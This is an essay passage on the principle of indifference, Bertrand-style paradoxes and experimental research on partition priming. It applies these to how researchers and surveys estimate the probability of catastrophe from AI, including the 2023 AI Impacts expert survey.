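Listing only equally specific outcomes isn't enough to avoid the problem, as van Fraassen's best-known example shows. The example belongs to a family of puzzles that the mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in the 1880s.

A factory makes iron cubes with edges up to 2 cm long, and we know nothing else about it. What is the probability that the next cube has an edge of at most 1 cm? Lengths up to 1 cm make up half of the possible range, so the answer seems to be 1/2. But these are also the cubes with a face area of at most 1 square centimetre, which is a quarter of the possible range of areas, so the answer also seems to be 1/4. Their volume is at most 1 cubic centimetre, which is an eighth of the possible range of volumes, so the answer seems to be 1/8 as well.

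Length, area and volume are all ordinary ways to describe a cube. Each calculation divides its range into equal parts, and none relies on adding extra outcomes to a list.

Most writers on Bertrand's puzzles say that such a question has no answer until someone specifies which quantity is equally likely to take any value in its range. Van Fraassen replies that this gives up the principle of indifference, since its whole purpose was to provide a probability when that information is missing. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, argues that there are only two strategies for resolving the paradox. One distinguishes between several problems that the same words could describe, and the other tries to turn the question into a well-posed problem with a single answer, which is what someone looking for an anchor needs.

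### Keynes and the finest list

The economist John Maynard Keynes, who named the principle in 1921, wanted to restrict it to indivisible alternatives. A list doesn't qualify if one of its outcomes can be split into two outcomes of the same kind. This rules out "extinction, survival", because survival can be split into survival with human control and survival without it. It also rules out the list of three, since survival with human control could be democratic or despotic, and extinction could come from a virus or a war.

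Keynes's rule may require splitting outcomes forever. Any range of lengths in the cube factory contains shorter ranges, so the rule never produces a list to which anyone could apply the principle.

Even where a finest list of outcomes exists, giving each outcome equal probability makes it impossible to learn from experience. The philosopher Schwarz illustrates this with 1,000 ravens, each either black or white. The finest outcomes are the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ complete lists of every raven's colour. After the first 100 ravens turn out to be black, 2⁹⁰⁰ lists are still possible. Only one of them makes every raven black, so the probability that they are all black is 1 in 2⁹⁰⁰, a number with 271 digits. The next raven still has only a 50% chance of being black, even after 999 black ones.

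For AI, the most detailed description of the future might give the position of every atom on Earth. Almost no arrangement of those atoms contains a living person, so dividing probability equally among the arrangements would put the chance of extinction very close to 100%. But the same method would have given a similar chance that everyone would be dead by last week, and their survival would be no reason to expect them to survive next week.

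### Jaynes and what a problem leaves out

The physicist E. T. Jaynes used what a problem leaves unspecified to help decide how to assign probabilities. If a question doesn't specify the units of measurement or the direction someone is facing, changing them shouldn't change the answer. Sometimes only one way of assigning probabilities meets this requirement.

Buffon's needle problem shows the idea at its best. Someone drops a needle on a floor with parallel lines two needle-lengths apart and wants to know the probability that it lands across a line. If every distance from the needle's point to the nearest line is equally likely, and so is every angle, the probability is 1/π, or about 32%. People have tried this many times, and their results agree very well with that figure. But one could replace the angle with the distance between the needle's two ends, measured at right angles to the lines.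 If every value of that distance is equally likely, the probability is 25%.

The problem doesn't specify which way the lines run, so turning the floor should make no difference. If all angles are equally likely, they remain so after the turn, but this isn't true of the heights. The requirement therefore rules out 25%.

A similar argument works for some cube factories. If it doesn't matter whether people measure in centimetres or inches, equal ratios should get equal probabilities, so a length between 1 and 2 is as likely as one between 2 and 4. For cubes with edges between 1 and 3 cm, the probability that the edge is at most 2 cm is log 2/log 3, or about 63%. Using areas between 1 and 9 cm², or the corresponding volumes, gives the same answer. But the method can't answer the original question, because a range that goes down to zero contains infinitely many intervals with the same ratio.

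It also fails when a problem contains two quantities that are related in a more complicated way. Van Fraassen reports an objection from Peter Milne, who considered a glass containing 10 cubic centimetres of wine and water, with at least 1 of each. The probability that at least half of it is water is about 27% if the prior is uniform on the logarithm of water's share of the total, but 50% if it is uniform on the logarithm of the ratio of wine to water. Jaynes conceded that his method didn't solve the wine-and-water problem, and that "complete ignorance" is too vague to determine any particular prior.

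Jaynes's approach explains why 50% seemed right for bloxors. Swapping "greeblic" and "non-greeblic" leaves the person with the same problem, because neither word means anything to them. People know a lot about extinction and survival, so swapping those two changes the problem.

Someone could still try the method on the yearly probability of extinction from AI. The result shouldn't depend on whether time is measured in years or months, so each tenfold range of probabilities would be equally likely, but the range as a whole needs limits. With limits of one in a million and one in 10, the probability for the first year is about 0.9%. Lowering the upper limit to one in 100 reduces it to about 0.1%, so the anchor depends largely on the choice of limits.

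### Huemer and the order of explanation

Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, suggests a way to choose between descriptions without relying on symmetry. If one fact explains another, a person should divide probability equally among the possibilities for the explaining fact.

In Huemer's example, someone draws a marble from a bag that contains only red, blue or green marbles, then turns a lamp on if the marble is red and off otherwise. Dividing the probability equally between "on" and "off" gives a 1/2 chance that the lamp is on, but dividing it equally among the three colours gives 1/3. Most people would choose 1/3, and Huemer's rule explains why, since the colour of the marble determines the state of the lamp.

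The rule also settles a puzzle like the cube factory. Sue's 100-mile drive takes between one and two hours, so her average speed is between 50 and 100 miles per hour. The probability that she took at most an hour and a half is 1/2 if all durations are equally likely, but 2/3 if all speeds are. Huemer chooses 2/3, because her speed explains how long the trip took.

His proposal also avoids the problem with the ravens. Suppose each run of a process produces either A or B, with a fixed but unknown chance of A. The chance explains the results, so a person should treat all values of the chance as equally likely, rather than all sequences of results. After 98 As in a row, the probability of another A is then 99%, whereas treating all sequences as equally likely would leave it at 50%. Huemer notes that Keynes was among those who accepted equal probabilities for sequences, which make learning from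 past results impossible.

Extinction and survival are like the lamp, because whether people survive depends on earlier facts, such as what AI systems try to do and whether anyone can stop them. Huemer's rule therefore counts against both 50% and a third, and supports equal division among the causes instead. But people can list the causes in different ways. With a 50% chance for each of titotal's four steps, doom is 6.25% likely. Someone who thinks failure is the default could name four safeguards that must all work for people to survive. Giving each a 50% chance makes doom 93.75% likely. Both lists consist of causes, so the order of explanation doesn't help to choose between them.

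Smithson makes this objection in general terms in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*. Huemer had suggested that when people disagree about which facts are most basic, they should divide probability equally among the competing theories. For example, the laws of nature might be deterministic, probabilistic, or mere summaries of what happens, so each theory gets 1/3. But one could also divide the same level of explanation into two options, that laws are mere summaries or that they are something more, and then the first gets 1/2.

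Smithson tries to repair Huemer's rule. Equal division gives a playing card a 1/52 probability of being the three of clubs if the list of options contains every card, but 1/2 if the list is "the three of clubs, some other card". The second list is unfair because one of its two options covers 51 cards. He proposes that each option cover the same number of the most specific possibilities at its level, which would permit a list of the four suits. This works for cards, but he finds no fair list of that kind for the laws of nature. He also finds it unclear how Huemer's rule applies to the cube factory. If a machine cuts the edges to a chosen length, length explains volume, but if it pours a chosen amount of iron into an adjustable mould, volume explains length.

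Huemer calls his proposal a partial solution and accepts that people often don't know which facts are most basic. When physicists discovered that atoms have parts, anyone following his rule would have had to start again with new prior probabilities. People who apply it to AI should expect to do the same whenever someone proposes a better theory of how AI systems acquire their aims.

### White's defence

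The philosopher Roger White defends the principle without looking for a correct list. Novack, in *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference*, sets out White's argument with a factory that makes square plates with sides up to 2 inches long. A visitor who knows nothing else might make two judgments:

1. They have no more reason to believe that the side is under 1 inch than that it is between 1 and 2 inches, and no less.
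2. They have no more reason to believe that the area is under 1 square inch than that it is between 1 and 2 square inches, and no less.

Plates with sides under 1 inch are exactly the plates with areas under 1 square inch, so a visitor who accepts both judgments must have as much reason to believe that the area is between 1 and 2 square inches as that the side is between 1 and 2 inches. But a side between 1 and 2 inches means an area between 1 and 4 square inches. The visitor would then have no more reason to believe that the area is between 1 and 4 square inches than that it is between 1 and 2, although the wider range includes the narrower one.

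Eva uses a bet to show how bad this would be. Suppose a person is equally confident in the two ranges and holds a ticket that pays a million dollars if the area is between 1 and 2. They wouldn't pay even a cent to exchange it for one that pays a million if the area is between 1 and 4.

The visitor reached this absurd conclusion without using the principle of indifference or any probabilities. White therefore blames the two judgments, at least one of which must be false. The principle requires equal credences only when the evidence really is symmetrical, so it doesn't cause the contradiction.

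White's argument applies to AI in the same way. A person might feel that they have no more reason to expect extinction than survival, and also no more reason to expect extinction than survival with human control. Their evidence can't support extinction equally with both, because survival also includes outcomes without human control. On his view, the person has made a mistake somewhere. They can't use the principle to find it, but if they do find it, the principle might still give them 50%, a third, or no probability at all.

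Novack thinks that this defence gives up too much. Supporters of the principle usually also believe that a person who knows nothing that bears on either of two claims has symmetrical evidence about them. The visitor to the factory knows nothing that bears on the sizes of the plates. If White is right, their evidence favours one of the ranges anyway, and it is hard to see what that evidence could be. This is a serious problem for the 50% anchor in particular, because its appeal is that people can supposedly use it when all they know is that they are ignorant.

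Novack prefers to keep both the visitor's judgments and deny that they can be combined. He imagines a witness who sees a getaway car and then looks at a long row of colour samples running from red to blue. The witness can't tell any two neighbouring samples apart, so has no more reason to pick one than the other. Yet the witness may have much more reason to pick the first sample than the last. But the example depends on differences too small to see, and the difference between an area of 1 to 2 and an area of 1 to 4 is obvious.

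A different explanation is that "no more reason to believe either" can mean either that the evidence supports two claims equally or that there is no way to rank them. If an urn holds marbles of completely unknown colours, a person may have no more reason to expect a black marble than a white one, or than one in a particular shade of white. But they have more reason to expect white than that one shade, so black can't have exactly as much support as both. If such claims can't always be ranked against each other, the visitor can't chain the comparisons together, even if both judgments are true.

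If extinction and survival are claims of this kind, then having no reason to favour one over the other doesn't justify 50%. A person with equal credences would be claiming, without evidence, that the two are equally likely. Some philosophers respond by replacing the single number with a range, but that leaves no single anchor to put into the shrinkage formula.

### Decisions without probabilities

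Someone who gives up on ignorance priors might hope to make decisions without any probabilities. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, shows that such decisions still depend on how people divide up the possibilities.

He begins with a choice between two options, A and B, and assigns a probability of 1/2 to each of two possible states of the world. Option A is worth 8 in the first state and 2 in the second, and option B is worth 1 and 7. Their expected values are 5 and 4, so A is better. If someone splits the second state into two states with the same consequences, each of the three states gets 1/3. The expected values become 4 and 5, and B is better. A government choosing between two precautions against AI could reverse its decision in this way without learning anything.

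Gustafsson then asks whether any sensible rule could ignore such splits. Consider three options with these values in three states:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If A and B are the only options, states 2 and 3 could be a single state that someone has split in two. Before the split, A was worth 2 in state 1 and 1 in the other state, and B was worth the reverse, so a person with no idea which state is more likely should be indifferent between them. If splitting makes no difference, they should still be indifferent. They should also be indifferent between B and C, which differ only in that the values in states 1 and 3 are swapped. So they should be indifferent between A and C. But C is at least as good as A in every state and better in state 2, so they should prefer C.

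Anyone who wants to ignore splits must therefore give up something else that seems obviously right. For example, someone who always chooses the option with the best worst case doesn't need to count states, but would be indifferent between A and C because the worst value of each is 1. Gustafsson considers counting two states as different only if some possible option would have different outcomes in them. He expects this would increase the number of states enormously, since almost any split would matter for some conceivable option.

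## Experiments on how the list of outcomes changes probability judgments

People tend to follow the principle of indifference even if they have never heard of it. Their probability estimates lean toward an equal division among the outcomes the question brings to mind. These experiments measure what people do, whereas the cube factory example raised the problem of which division is correct.

Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked some participants for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the next week, and others for the probability that the hottest day of the next week would be Sunday. Both questions describe the same event, but the first suggests two cases (Sunday is hotter or it isn't), with an ignorance prior of 1/2, and the second suggests seven days, with an ignorance prior of 1/7. University of Chicago undergraduates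 gave median answers of 30% to the first question and 15% to the second, according to a review by Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005) in *Experimental Business Research*.

The weather question was one of three in an experiment with 94 participants. The other two asked whether a particular team would win a women's lacrosse title and whether General Motors would rise the most of the 30 stocks in the Dow Jones index. When the wording suggested many cases, 49% of answers matched 1/n, compared with 19% when it suggested two.

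Fox and Rottenstreich tested whether the many-case wording simply makes any event sound less likely. They asked 42 people how likely it was that the warmest day of the week would fall on a weekday, a question for which that wording should raise the estimate. Two cases, weekday or weekend, give an ignorance prior of 50%, but five days out of seven give 71%. The mean answers were 61% and 72%, although the medians were almost the same.

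They also tested people who had some evidence to go on. They told 73 participants that a company would make job offers to 10 of its 100 applicants, then showed them part of a recommendation letter that described one applicant, K.T., as cheerful, bright and hardworking but somewhat set in her ways. The median estimate of her chance of getting an offer was 40% with the two-case wording and 23% with the many-case wording.

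In the last experiment, 144 people chose between a guaranteed $10 and a bet that paid $50 if General Motors rose the most that day. When the bet's description compared General Motors with the other stocks, 23% chose the bet, versus 11% when the description referred to "the stock" that rose the most. Some randomly picked participants received what they had chosen.

### A replication with 603 people

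These were small experiments on students. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated most of them with 603 American adults recruited online. Reviewers approved the methods and planned analysis before data collection, as a registered report requires. Each participant answered all the questions in random order; 300 saw the two-case wording and 303 the many-case wording. Ding and Feldman replaced General Motors, which had left the index, with IBM, and now told participants that the lacrosse league had seven teams.

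The table gives the figure for the two-case wording first in each pair. The ignorance priors are those of the replication.

| Question | Ignorance priors | Medians in 2003 | Medians in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50%, 14% | 30%, 15% | 23.75%, 15% |
| A particular team wins the title | 50%, 14% | – | 20%, 15% |
| A particular stock rises the most | 50%, 3% | – | 10%, 5% |
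| The warmest day is a weekday | 50%, 71% | 69%, 71% | 60%, 71% |
| K.T. gets a job offer | 50%, 10% | 40%, 23% | 70%, 50% |

The wording clearly changed the answers about Sunday, the weekday and the job offer. The evidence for the lacrosse question is weaker, because a test that compares ranks found a difference but a test that compares means did not. For the stock question, neither test found a reliable difference, and the means were close, at 19.8% and 18.0%. The choice study also failed to replicate. With the two-case wording, 21% of participants chose the bet, compared with 24% with the many-case wording. This small difference is in the opposite direction from the one predicted and could easily be chance.

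Most of the effects were smaller than the originals. The effect on the Sunday question was 0.25 standard deviations, compared with about 0.55 for the original experiment's three questions together. The effect on the weekday question fell from 0.87 to 0.48. Only the job-offer effect stayed close to its original size, at 0.40 compared with 0.47.

The choice study may have failed for several reasons. Ding and Feldman paid everyone a fixed amount, so nobody could win the $50. The original result was also weak, passing a one-sided test of significance at the 5% level but narrowly missing the threshold for a two-sided one. A reviewer, in comments published with Espinosa (2025), *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, thought that people might behave differently when they choose than when they state a probability. Other evidence on choices is mixed too. *Partition Dependence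 in Consumer Choice* (Reichelson, Zax and colleagues, 2017) reports three experiments, with 300 people in all, that found no clear sign that the arrangement of candy in bowls affected which candies people took, though it does not dispute the phenomenon in general. The effect has better support for stated probabilities, which are what people give when asked for their p(doom).

The wording of a question only partly determines how people divide up the possibilities. When Ding and Feldman asked whether Sunday would be hotter than every other day, 34% of participants still answered within five percentage points of 1/7, and only 19% within five points of 1/2. Most people know that a week has seven days without being reminded. Unfamiliar subjects have no such obvious list of outcomes, so the wording might matter more.

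### Starting from equal division

Researchers had seen something similar in the 1970s, when they studied fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to list the ways a system can fail. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked novices and experts how likely various causes were to explain, for example, why a car wouldn't start. The tree had branches such as "dead battery" and "ignition system", and a final branch for all other causes. When the researchers removed some branches, the causes on them became part of "all other causes", so its probability should have risen by the total probability people had given the removed branches. It rose by less, and the rest of the probability went to the branches still on the tree.

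The usual explanation was that people forget causes they can't see. Fox and Clemen tested this by asking people how likely it was that a business school other than Wharton would come top of the next *Business Week* ranking. According to Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, naming the obvious rivals within that single option ("Chicago or Harvard or Kellogg or Stanford or another school") did not raise the probability people gave it, but giving each rival its own branch raised the total. Since both versions reminded people of the same schools, forgetting can't be the whole explanation.

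In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by giving every listed event the same probability and then adjust for what they know, but don't adjust enough. Something similar happens when people divide up things other than probability. In a 1988 experiment on evaluating jobs, one group of business students gave job security a weight of 0.30. Another group, for whom it was split into two items, gave the two a combined weight of 0.44.

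Even specialists in probability show the effect. Fox and Clemen asked members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study how to make decisions under uncertainty, how many members their society would have in five years. Half of them saw a list of five ranges in which "more than 1,000" was a single range, with an ignorance prior of 20%. The other half saw a list in which four of the five ranges were above 1,000, with a combined ignorance prior of 80%. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second.

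A simple formula describes this behaviour. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model a judgment as a mixture of a person's underlying support for an event and equal division:

judgment = λ × underlying support + (1 − λ)/n

Underlying support is the probability the person would give if the list had no influence, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. If the event covers x of the n outcomes, the last term is (1 − λ) × x/n. This is the shrinkage formula again, with 1/n as the anchor and 1 − λ as its weight, but here the person hasn't chosen the anchor or the weight and may not know that they are shrinking their estimate.

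The medians for the Sunday question in the replication show how it works. If s is the underlying support, then

23.75% = λs + (1 − λ) × 50%

15% = λs + (1 − λ) × 14.3%

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 8.75% = (1 − λ) × 35.7%, so 1 − λ is about 0.25. Putting this back into either equation gives an underlying support of about 15%. Participants acted as if they thought Sunday had a 15% chance of being the hottest day and then moved their estimate a quarter of the way toward equal division.

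This calculation is only an illustration, because the medians come from two different groups of people and it assumes that both groups had the same λ and the same underlying support. Still, the 2003 medians also give an underlying support of 15% to 16%, with a larger weight of 0.42 on equal division. For the Decision Analysis Society, the weight is again 0.25, and the underlying support for more than 1,000 members is about 9%.

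For the job-offer question, the replication's medians of 70% and 50% imply a weight of 0.5 on equal division and underlying support of 90%, while the 2003 medians imply support of 33%. Only 10 of the 100 applicants would get an offer, and a letter that calls someone cheerful and set in her ways is hardly strong enough evidence for 90%. If the model is right, removing the list's influence reveals what people think apart from it, and that may be less accurate than the answer they gave.

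Dividing probability equally among the listed outcomes can also lead people toward a sensible answer. The seven-case wording did so because each day of the week is about equally likely to be the hottest, with a chance of roughly one in seven. There is no comparable reason to assign equal probabilities to "extinction" and "survival".

### Knowledge and doubt

The list affects people's judgments less when they know more about the subject. Fox and Clemen asked MBA students where two stock indexes would close at the end of the year. The students' median rating of their own knowledge was 7 out of 10 for the American NASDAQ and 0 for the Jakarta index. Each list had four ranges. One list gave "4,000 or below" as a single range, and the other split it into three. The table shows the median probability that the index would close at 4,000 or below.

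| Index | One range of four | Three ranges of four |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 25% | 75% |
| Jakarta | 25% | 75% |
| NASDAQ | 25% | 50% |

For Jakarta, the medians match the ignorance priors exactly, so the linear model puts all the weight on equal division and we can't infer anything about what the students believed. For the NASDAQ, the weight is 0.5. These students had already studied probability and decision trees, but that evidently didn't stop them from dividing probability equally for an index they knew nothing about.

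See, Fox and Rottenstreich (2006) controlled how much people knew by teaching them the frequencies. Participants watched objects flash on a screen, each with one of four shapes and one of two colours, and then estimated how often each kind had appeared. Their estimates leaned toward 1/4 for shapes and 1/2 for colours. When the objects appeared more slowly and more often, the effect shrank considerably but did not disappear.

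Doubt about one's own answer also seems to matter. Enke and Graeber (2019), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, showed people coloured balls from a bag that a computer had picked at random, and asked for the probability that it was bag A. Participants knew each bag's contents and its chance of being picked. In one version the only alternative was bag B. In another, nine bags with the same mix of colours as bag B replaced it and shared its probability. The correct answer was therefore the same in both versions, but the average estimate for bag A was 3.75 percentage points lower with ten bags.

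Participants also gave a range that they were certain contained the correct answer. Those with wider ranges responded more to the number of bags. In Enke and Graeber's regression, the extra bags lower the estimate by about 2 points for someone who is certain of their answer and by nearly 8 for someone at the top of the uncertainty scale.

These results fit the linear model only loosely. When the correct answer rose by one point, the average estimate rose by only 0.64 points, as if participants gave a weight of 0.36 to some fixed value. If the extra bags had lowered that value from 50% to 10%, estimates should have fallen by about 14 points. Perhaps most people kept thinking in terms of "A or not A" even with ten bags, or perhaps some were guessing.

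A similar change affected how people valued lotteries. When Enke and Graeber split a lottery's losing outcome into nine outcomes that paid nothing, participants' valuations fell by about 10% of the prize. There was no clear effect for lotteries in which they could only lose money.

Enke and Graeber (2023) report that people who feel less sure of their answers give probabilities closer to 50%, including in forecasts of inflation and the stock market. Making a task more complicated made people less sure and moved their answers closer to 50%. Someone who feels unsure about AI may therefore have already moved their estimate toward 50% before anyone advised them to be humble.

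*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* offers a more charitable explanation of these results. It proposes that people recall a limited number of examples and combine them with a prior that treats the listed outcomes alike. Suppose there are n listed outcomes and the prior counts as one imaginary example of each. Someone who recalls m real examples then gives equal division a weight of n/(n + m), which for two outcomes is the formula from the coin example, 2/(m + 2). With ten recalled examples, the weight is 0.17 for two outcomes and 0.41 for seven. The weight can therefore differ between the two wordings, whereas the calculation about Sunday assumed it was the same.

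If people do reason like this, the pull toward equal division is partly a sensible response to a lack of evidence. Without it, they would rely entirely on the few examples they happened to think of. This justifies having a prior, but not taking it from the question's wording, because rephrasing the question would then change the prior for the same event.

### Ways to reduce the effect

Learning more about a subject helps, but people can't always do that. Someone who doesn't know whether to think of two cases or seven could instead give a range that includes both 14% and 50%. Smithson and Segale studied such ranges in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* (2009) and found that people's lower and upper probabilities also shifted with the list. (This is the psychologist Michael Smithson, not the philosopher who criticised Huemer's rule.) When the wording suggested a list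 that conflicted with the correct one, some participants widened their range to cover both, but others did not.

Asking about the opposite event doesn't solve the problem either. Ding and Feldman also had every participant estimate the probability that each event would not happen. The two estimates generally added up to about 100%, but the wording affected both.

People could also break a question into steps and estimate how likely each is given the ones before it, but judgments of conditional probability have the same weakness. Fox and Levav, in *Partition–Edit–Count*, found that people typically divide the possibilities into cases they treat as interchangeable, cross out the ones that new information excludes, and count what remains. The Monty Hall puzzle shows how this can go wrong. A prize is behind one of three doors, a contestant picks one, and a host who knows where the prize is opens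 another door with nothing behind it. Two doors remain, so most people say that each has a 1/2 chance, but the contestant's original door still has only a 1/3 chance. Someone who estimates the steps toward an AI catastrophe one by one could make this kind of error at every step.

Clemen and Ulu try to remove the pull toward equal division from people's answers by arithmetic. Their correction uses a property of the linear model that they call interior additivity. Subtracting one judgment from another cancels the equal-division term if the term is the same in both.

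For example, suppose someone's underlying probabilities for tomorrow's highest temperature are 20% for below 15°C, 30% for 15 to 20°C and 50% for above 20°C. They answer three separate yes-or-no questions, with a weight of 0.25 on equal division, which adds 12.5 percentage points to each answer:

| Question | Underlying probability | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15°C? | 20% | 27.5% |
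| Below 20°C? | 50% | 50% |
| Between 15 and 20°C? | 30% | 35% |

An analyst who sees only the stated probabilities can calculate the underlying one. Subtracting 27.5% from 50% gives 22.5% for the middle range, but the direct answer was 35%. The difference of 12.5 percentage points is the equal-division term, (1 − λ)/2, so λ is 0.75. Dividing 22.5% by 0.75 gives the underlying 30%.

Clemen and Ulu present preliminary evidence that a method based on this property reduces partition dependence. The arithmetic works in the example because I made the answers fit the model. Real answers also contain random error, which could easily be as large as the gap the analyst wants to measure, and they may depend on earlier answers. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, added this dependence to the model and applied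 it to two sets of expert probabilities. The size of the biases depended on the order of the questions and on whether they appeared on the same page. The biases persisted even in carefully designed questionnaires, so Prava and colleagues recommend estimating them and correcting the answers afterwards.

### Removing the pull from an estimate of AI catastrophe

These experiments complicate the advice to shrink. If an estimate already contains a pull toward 1/n, the right correction may be to remove it, which moves the estimate away from 1/n:

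underlying support = (stated estimate − (1 − λ)/n)/λ

Suppose someone puts AI catastrophe at 30% on a yes-or-no question, and the weight on equal division is 0.25, as in the Sunday example. Their underlying estimate is then about 23%. Advice to be humble and move halfway to 50% would raise their answer to 40%, further from that estimate. If they had given 30% on a list of ten outcomes instead, their underlying estimate would be about 37%, so removing the pull toward equal division would raise the estimate.

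The same formula limits how much pull toward 50% an extreme estimate can contain. Someone with an underlying estimate of zero would still answer (1 − λ)/2 to a yes-or-no question. So if the person at 1% in the opening example was thinking of two outcomes, their weight on equal division is at most 0.02. For the person at 90%, the limit is 0.2. If their weight is 0.1, their underlying estimate is about 94%, so correcting for the pull would make their estimate more extreme. On a list of 100 outcomes, 1% is exactly the ignorance prior, and someone who gives it may know nothing about the question, like the students who knew nothing about the Jakarta index.

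Someone may have reason to shrink an estimate even after removing the pull, because the underlying view can itself be far too confident, as in the job-offer question. If removing the pull lowers their estimate from 30% to 23%, they could then move halfway to a deliberately chosen anchor of 5% and end at about 14%. If they skipped the removal, they would end at 17.5%.

We can't infer λ for an AI researcher from these experiments. The participants estimated things like temperatures and stock prices, and most of them had no reason to have thought about the questions before. A researcher who has spent ten years on AI safety may have a settled view that the wording of a question hardly changes. The members of the Decision Analysis Society are the closest comparison, but they are experts in making probability judgments, and probably few of them had studied how their society would grow.

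However, expertise in AI may not protect people as well as knowledge of the NASDAQ does. See and colleagues' participants improved by watching how often each shape appeared, and people who follow the NASDAQ can see where it closes every day. AI researchers know a great deal about AI systems, but they have no observed frequency of AI catastrophes to learn from. They may also have their own list of outcomes in mind, however the question is worded. If a researcher has always thought of the future as "doom or no doom", all their estimates could be biased toward 50%, and rewording the question might not reveal the bias.

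A survey could measure part of this by randomly giving researchers different lists of the same possible futures. The difference between the groups' estimates would measure the average effect of the lists, but not how much of any one person's 30% comes from the list.

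## How questions about AI catastrophe divide up the future

One large survey comes close to that experiment. For the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the Berkeley research group AI Impacts collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes the survey. Nearly all of the researchers estimated the chance of a disastrous outcome twice, once as part of a list of five outcomes and once in answer to a direct question about extinction.

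They answered in October 2023, and opinion may have changed since then. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024. In a July 2025 reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), the group's leader, Katja Grace, wrote that the results should be out soon. In June 2026, the group's *FAQ* about its methods still listed them as "coming soon". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, only about 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic, though that was a different question.

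### Five outcomes or two

For the five-outcome question, the researchers had to assume that machines will at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). They divided 100% probability among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. Each outcome has an ignorance prior of 20%.

| Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, for example if human flourishing grows rapidly | 10% | 23% |
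| Good overall | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| Bad overall | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, for example if humanity dies out | 5% | 9% |

These figures come from 2,704 answers. (The medians don't add up to 100% because each is the middle answer for its own row.)

Each researcher also received one of three direct questions at random. All three were about extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment, but they differed in cause or deadline.

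| Cause and deadline | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

A direct question suggests two outcomes, catastrophe or no catastrophe, with an ignorance prior of 50%. If the researchers leaned toward equal division, they should have given higher estimates in reply to the direct questions than on the list. The means fit this prediction. Using the linear model with the 9% from the list and the 16.2% from the first direct question,

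9% = λs + (1 − λ) × 20%

16.2% = λs + (1 − λ) × 50%

The weight on equal division is 0.24, almost the same as in the replication's question about the hottest day of the week, and the underlying support, s, is 5.5%.

The median is 5% for the list and for two of the three direct questions, which implies no pull. But a minority of researchers could have raised the mean without changing the median. Suppose 16% of them put catastrophe at 5% on the list but at 50% when asked directly, and everyone else gave the same answer twice. The mean would rise by the observed 7.2 points, and the median could stay at 5%.

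The 2022 survey is a reason to doubt this explanation. That year the mean was 14% for "extremely bad" and 15.7% for the first direct question, so the same calculation gives a weight of only 0.06. That figure is rough because only 149 people answered the direct question. Still, the mean for "extremely bad" fell by five points between the two surveys, while the mean for the direct question hardly moved. Both surveys listed the same outcomes, so the list can't explain why the gap grew.

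### Similar wording, different events

The questions also refer to different events. "Extremely bad" could include a future in which people survive and keep control but suffer terribly, which the direct questions leave out. The five-outcome question also assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that it will ever exist, and a 10% chance that it would go extremely badly if it did, should put the overall chance of disaster from it at 8%.

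Both differences should make the answers on the list higher than the direct ones. However, the direct questions cover AI advances of every kind, including weaker systems that help someone engineer a pandemic, which should raise the direct answers. Nobody can tell from the means how much of the 7.2-point gap comes from the events and how much from the number of outcomes.

AI Impacts acknowledges that some respondents mentioned disasters other than extinction in their written comments, so it isn't clear how much of the probability they gave was for everyone dying.

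All three direct questions are yes-or-no questions, so the number of outcomes can't explain the differences between them. A catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of catastrophe caused by AI advances, so it should be no more likely. Yet the researchers who were asked the narrower question gave a higher mean and twice the median. The gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the means differed in the same direction in 2022. Perhaps the mention of lost control gave some people a vivid story to judge. Others may have misread the question as asking how likely a catastrophe would be if people lost control of AI.

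The deadline and the breadth of the event can matter far more than this. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a project with 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25%, which was 250 times the sceptics' 0.1%. For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the same groups gave 40% and 30%. These outcomes included cases in which AI causes at least half of the population to die and human wellbeing to fall sharply. The sceptics had good reason to give a much higher number to the second question, since it covers more outcomes and over ten times as many years.

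*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how many things can change at once. An audience at Harvard answered an adapted version of the first direct question by choosing a range of probabilities. Before the event, the median answer was the 40–60% range, and the mean was 50.5%. The paper attributes the large difference from the AI researchers' answers to several likely causes:

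- the audience had chosen to attend an event about the subject;
- it was a different population from the researchers;
- the question had an added remark about AI development being "unimpeded";
- people chose a range instead of writing a number;
- more than two years of AI progress had passed.

Only the answer ranges resemble a partition. Someone with no opinion might choose the middle of the scale, which here was about 50%. To test whether this happened, a researcher would have to randomly assign members of one audience to receive either the ranges or a blank space for their answer.

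### Percentages and "1 in X"

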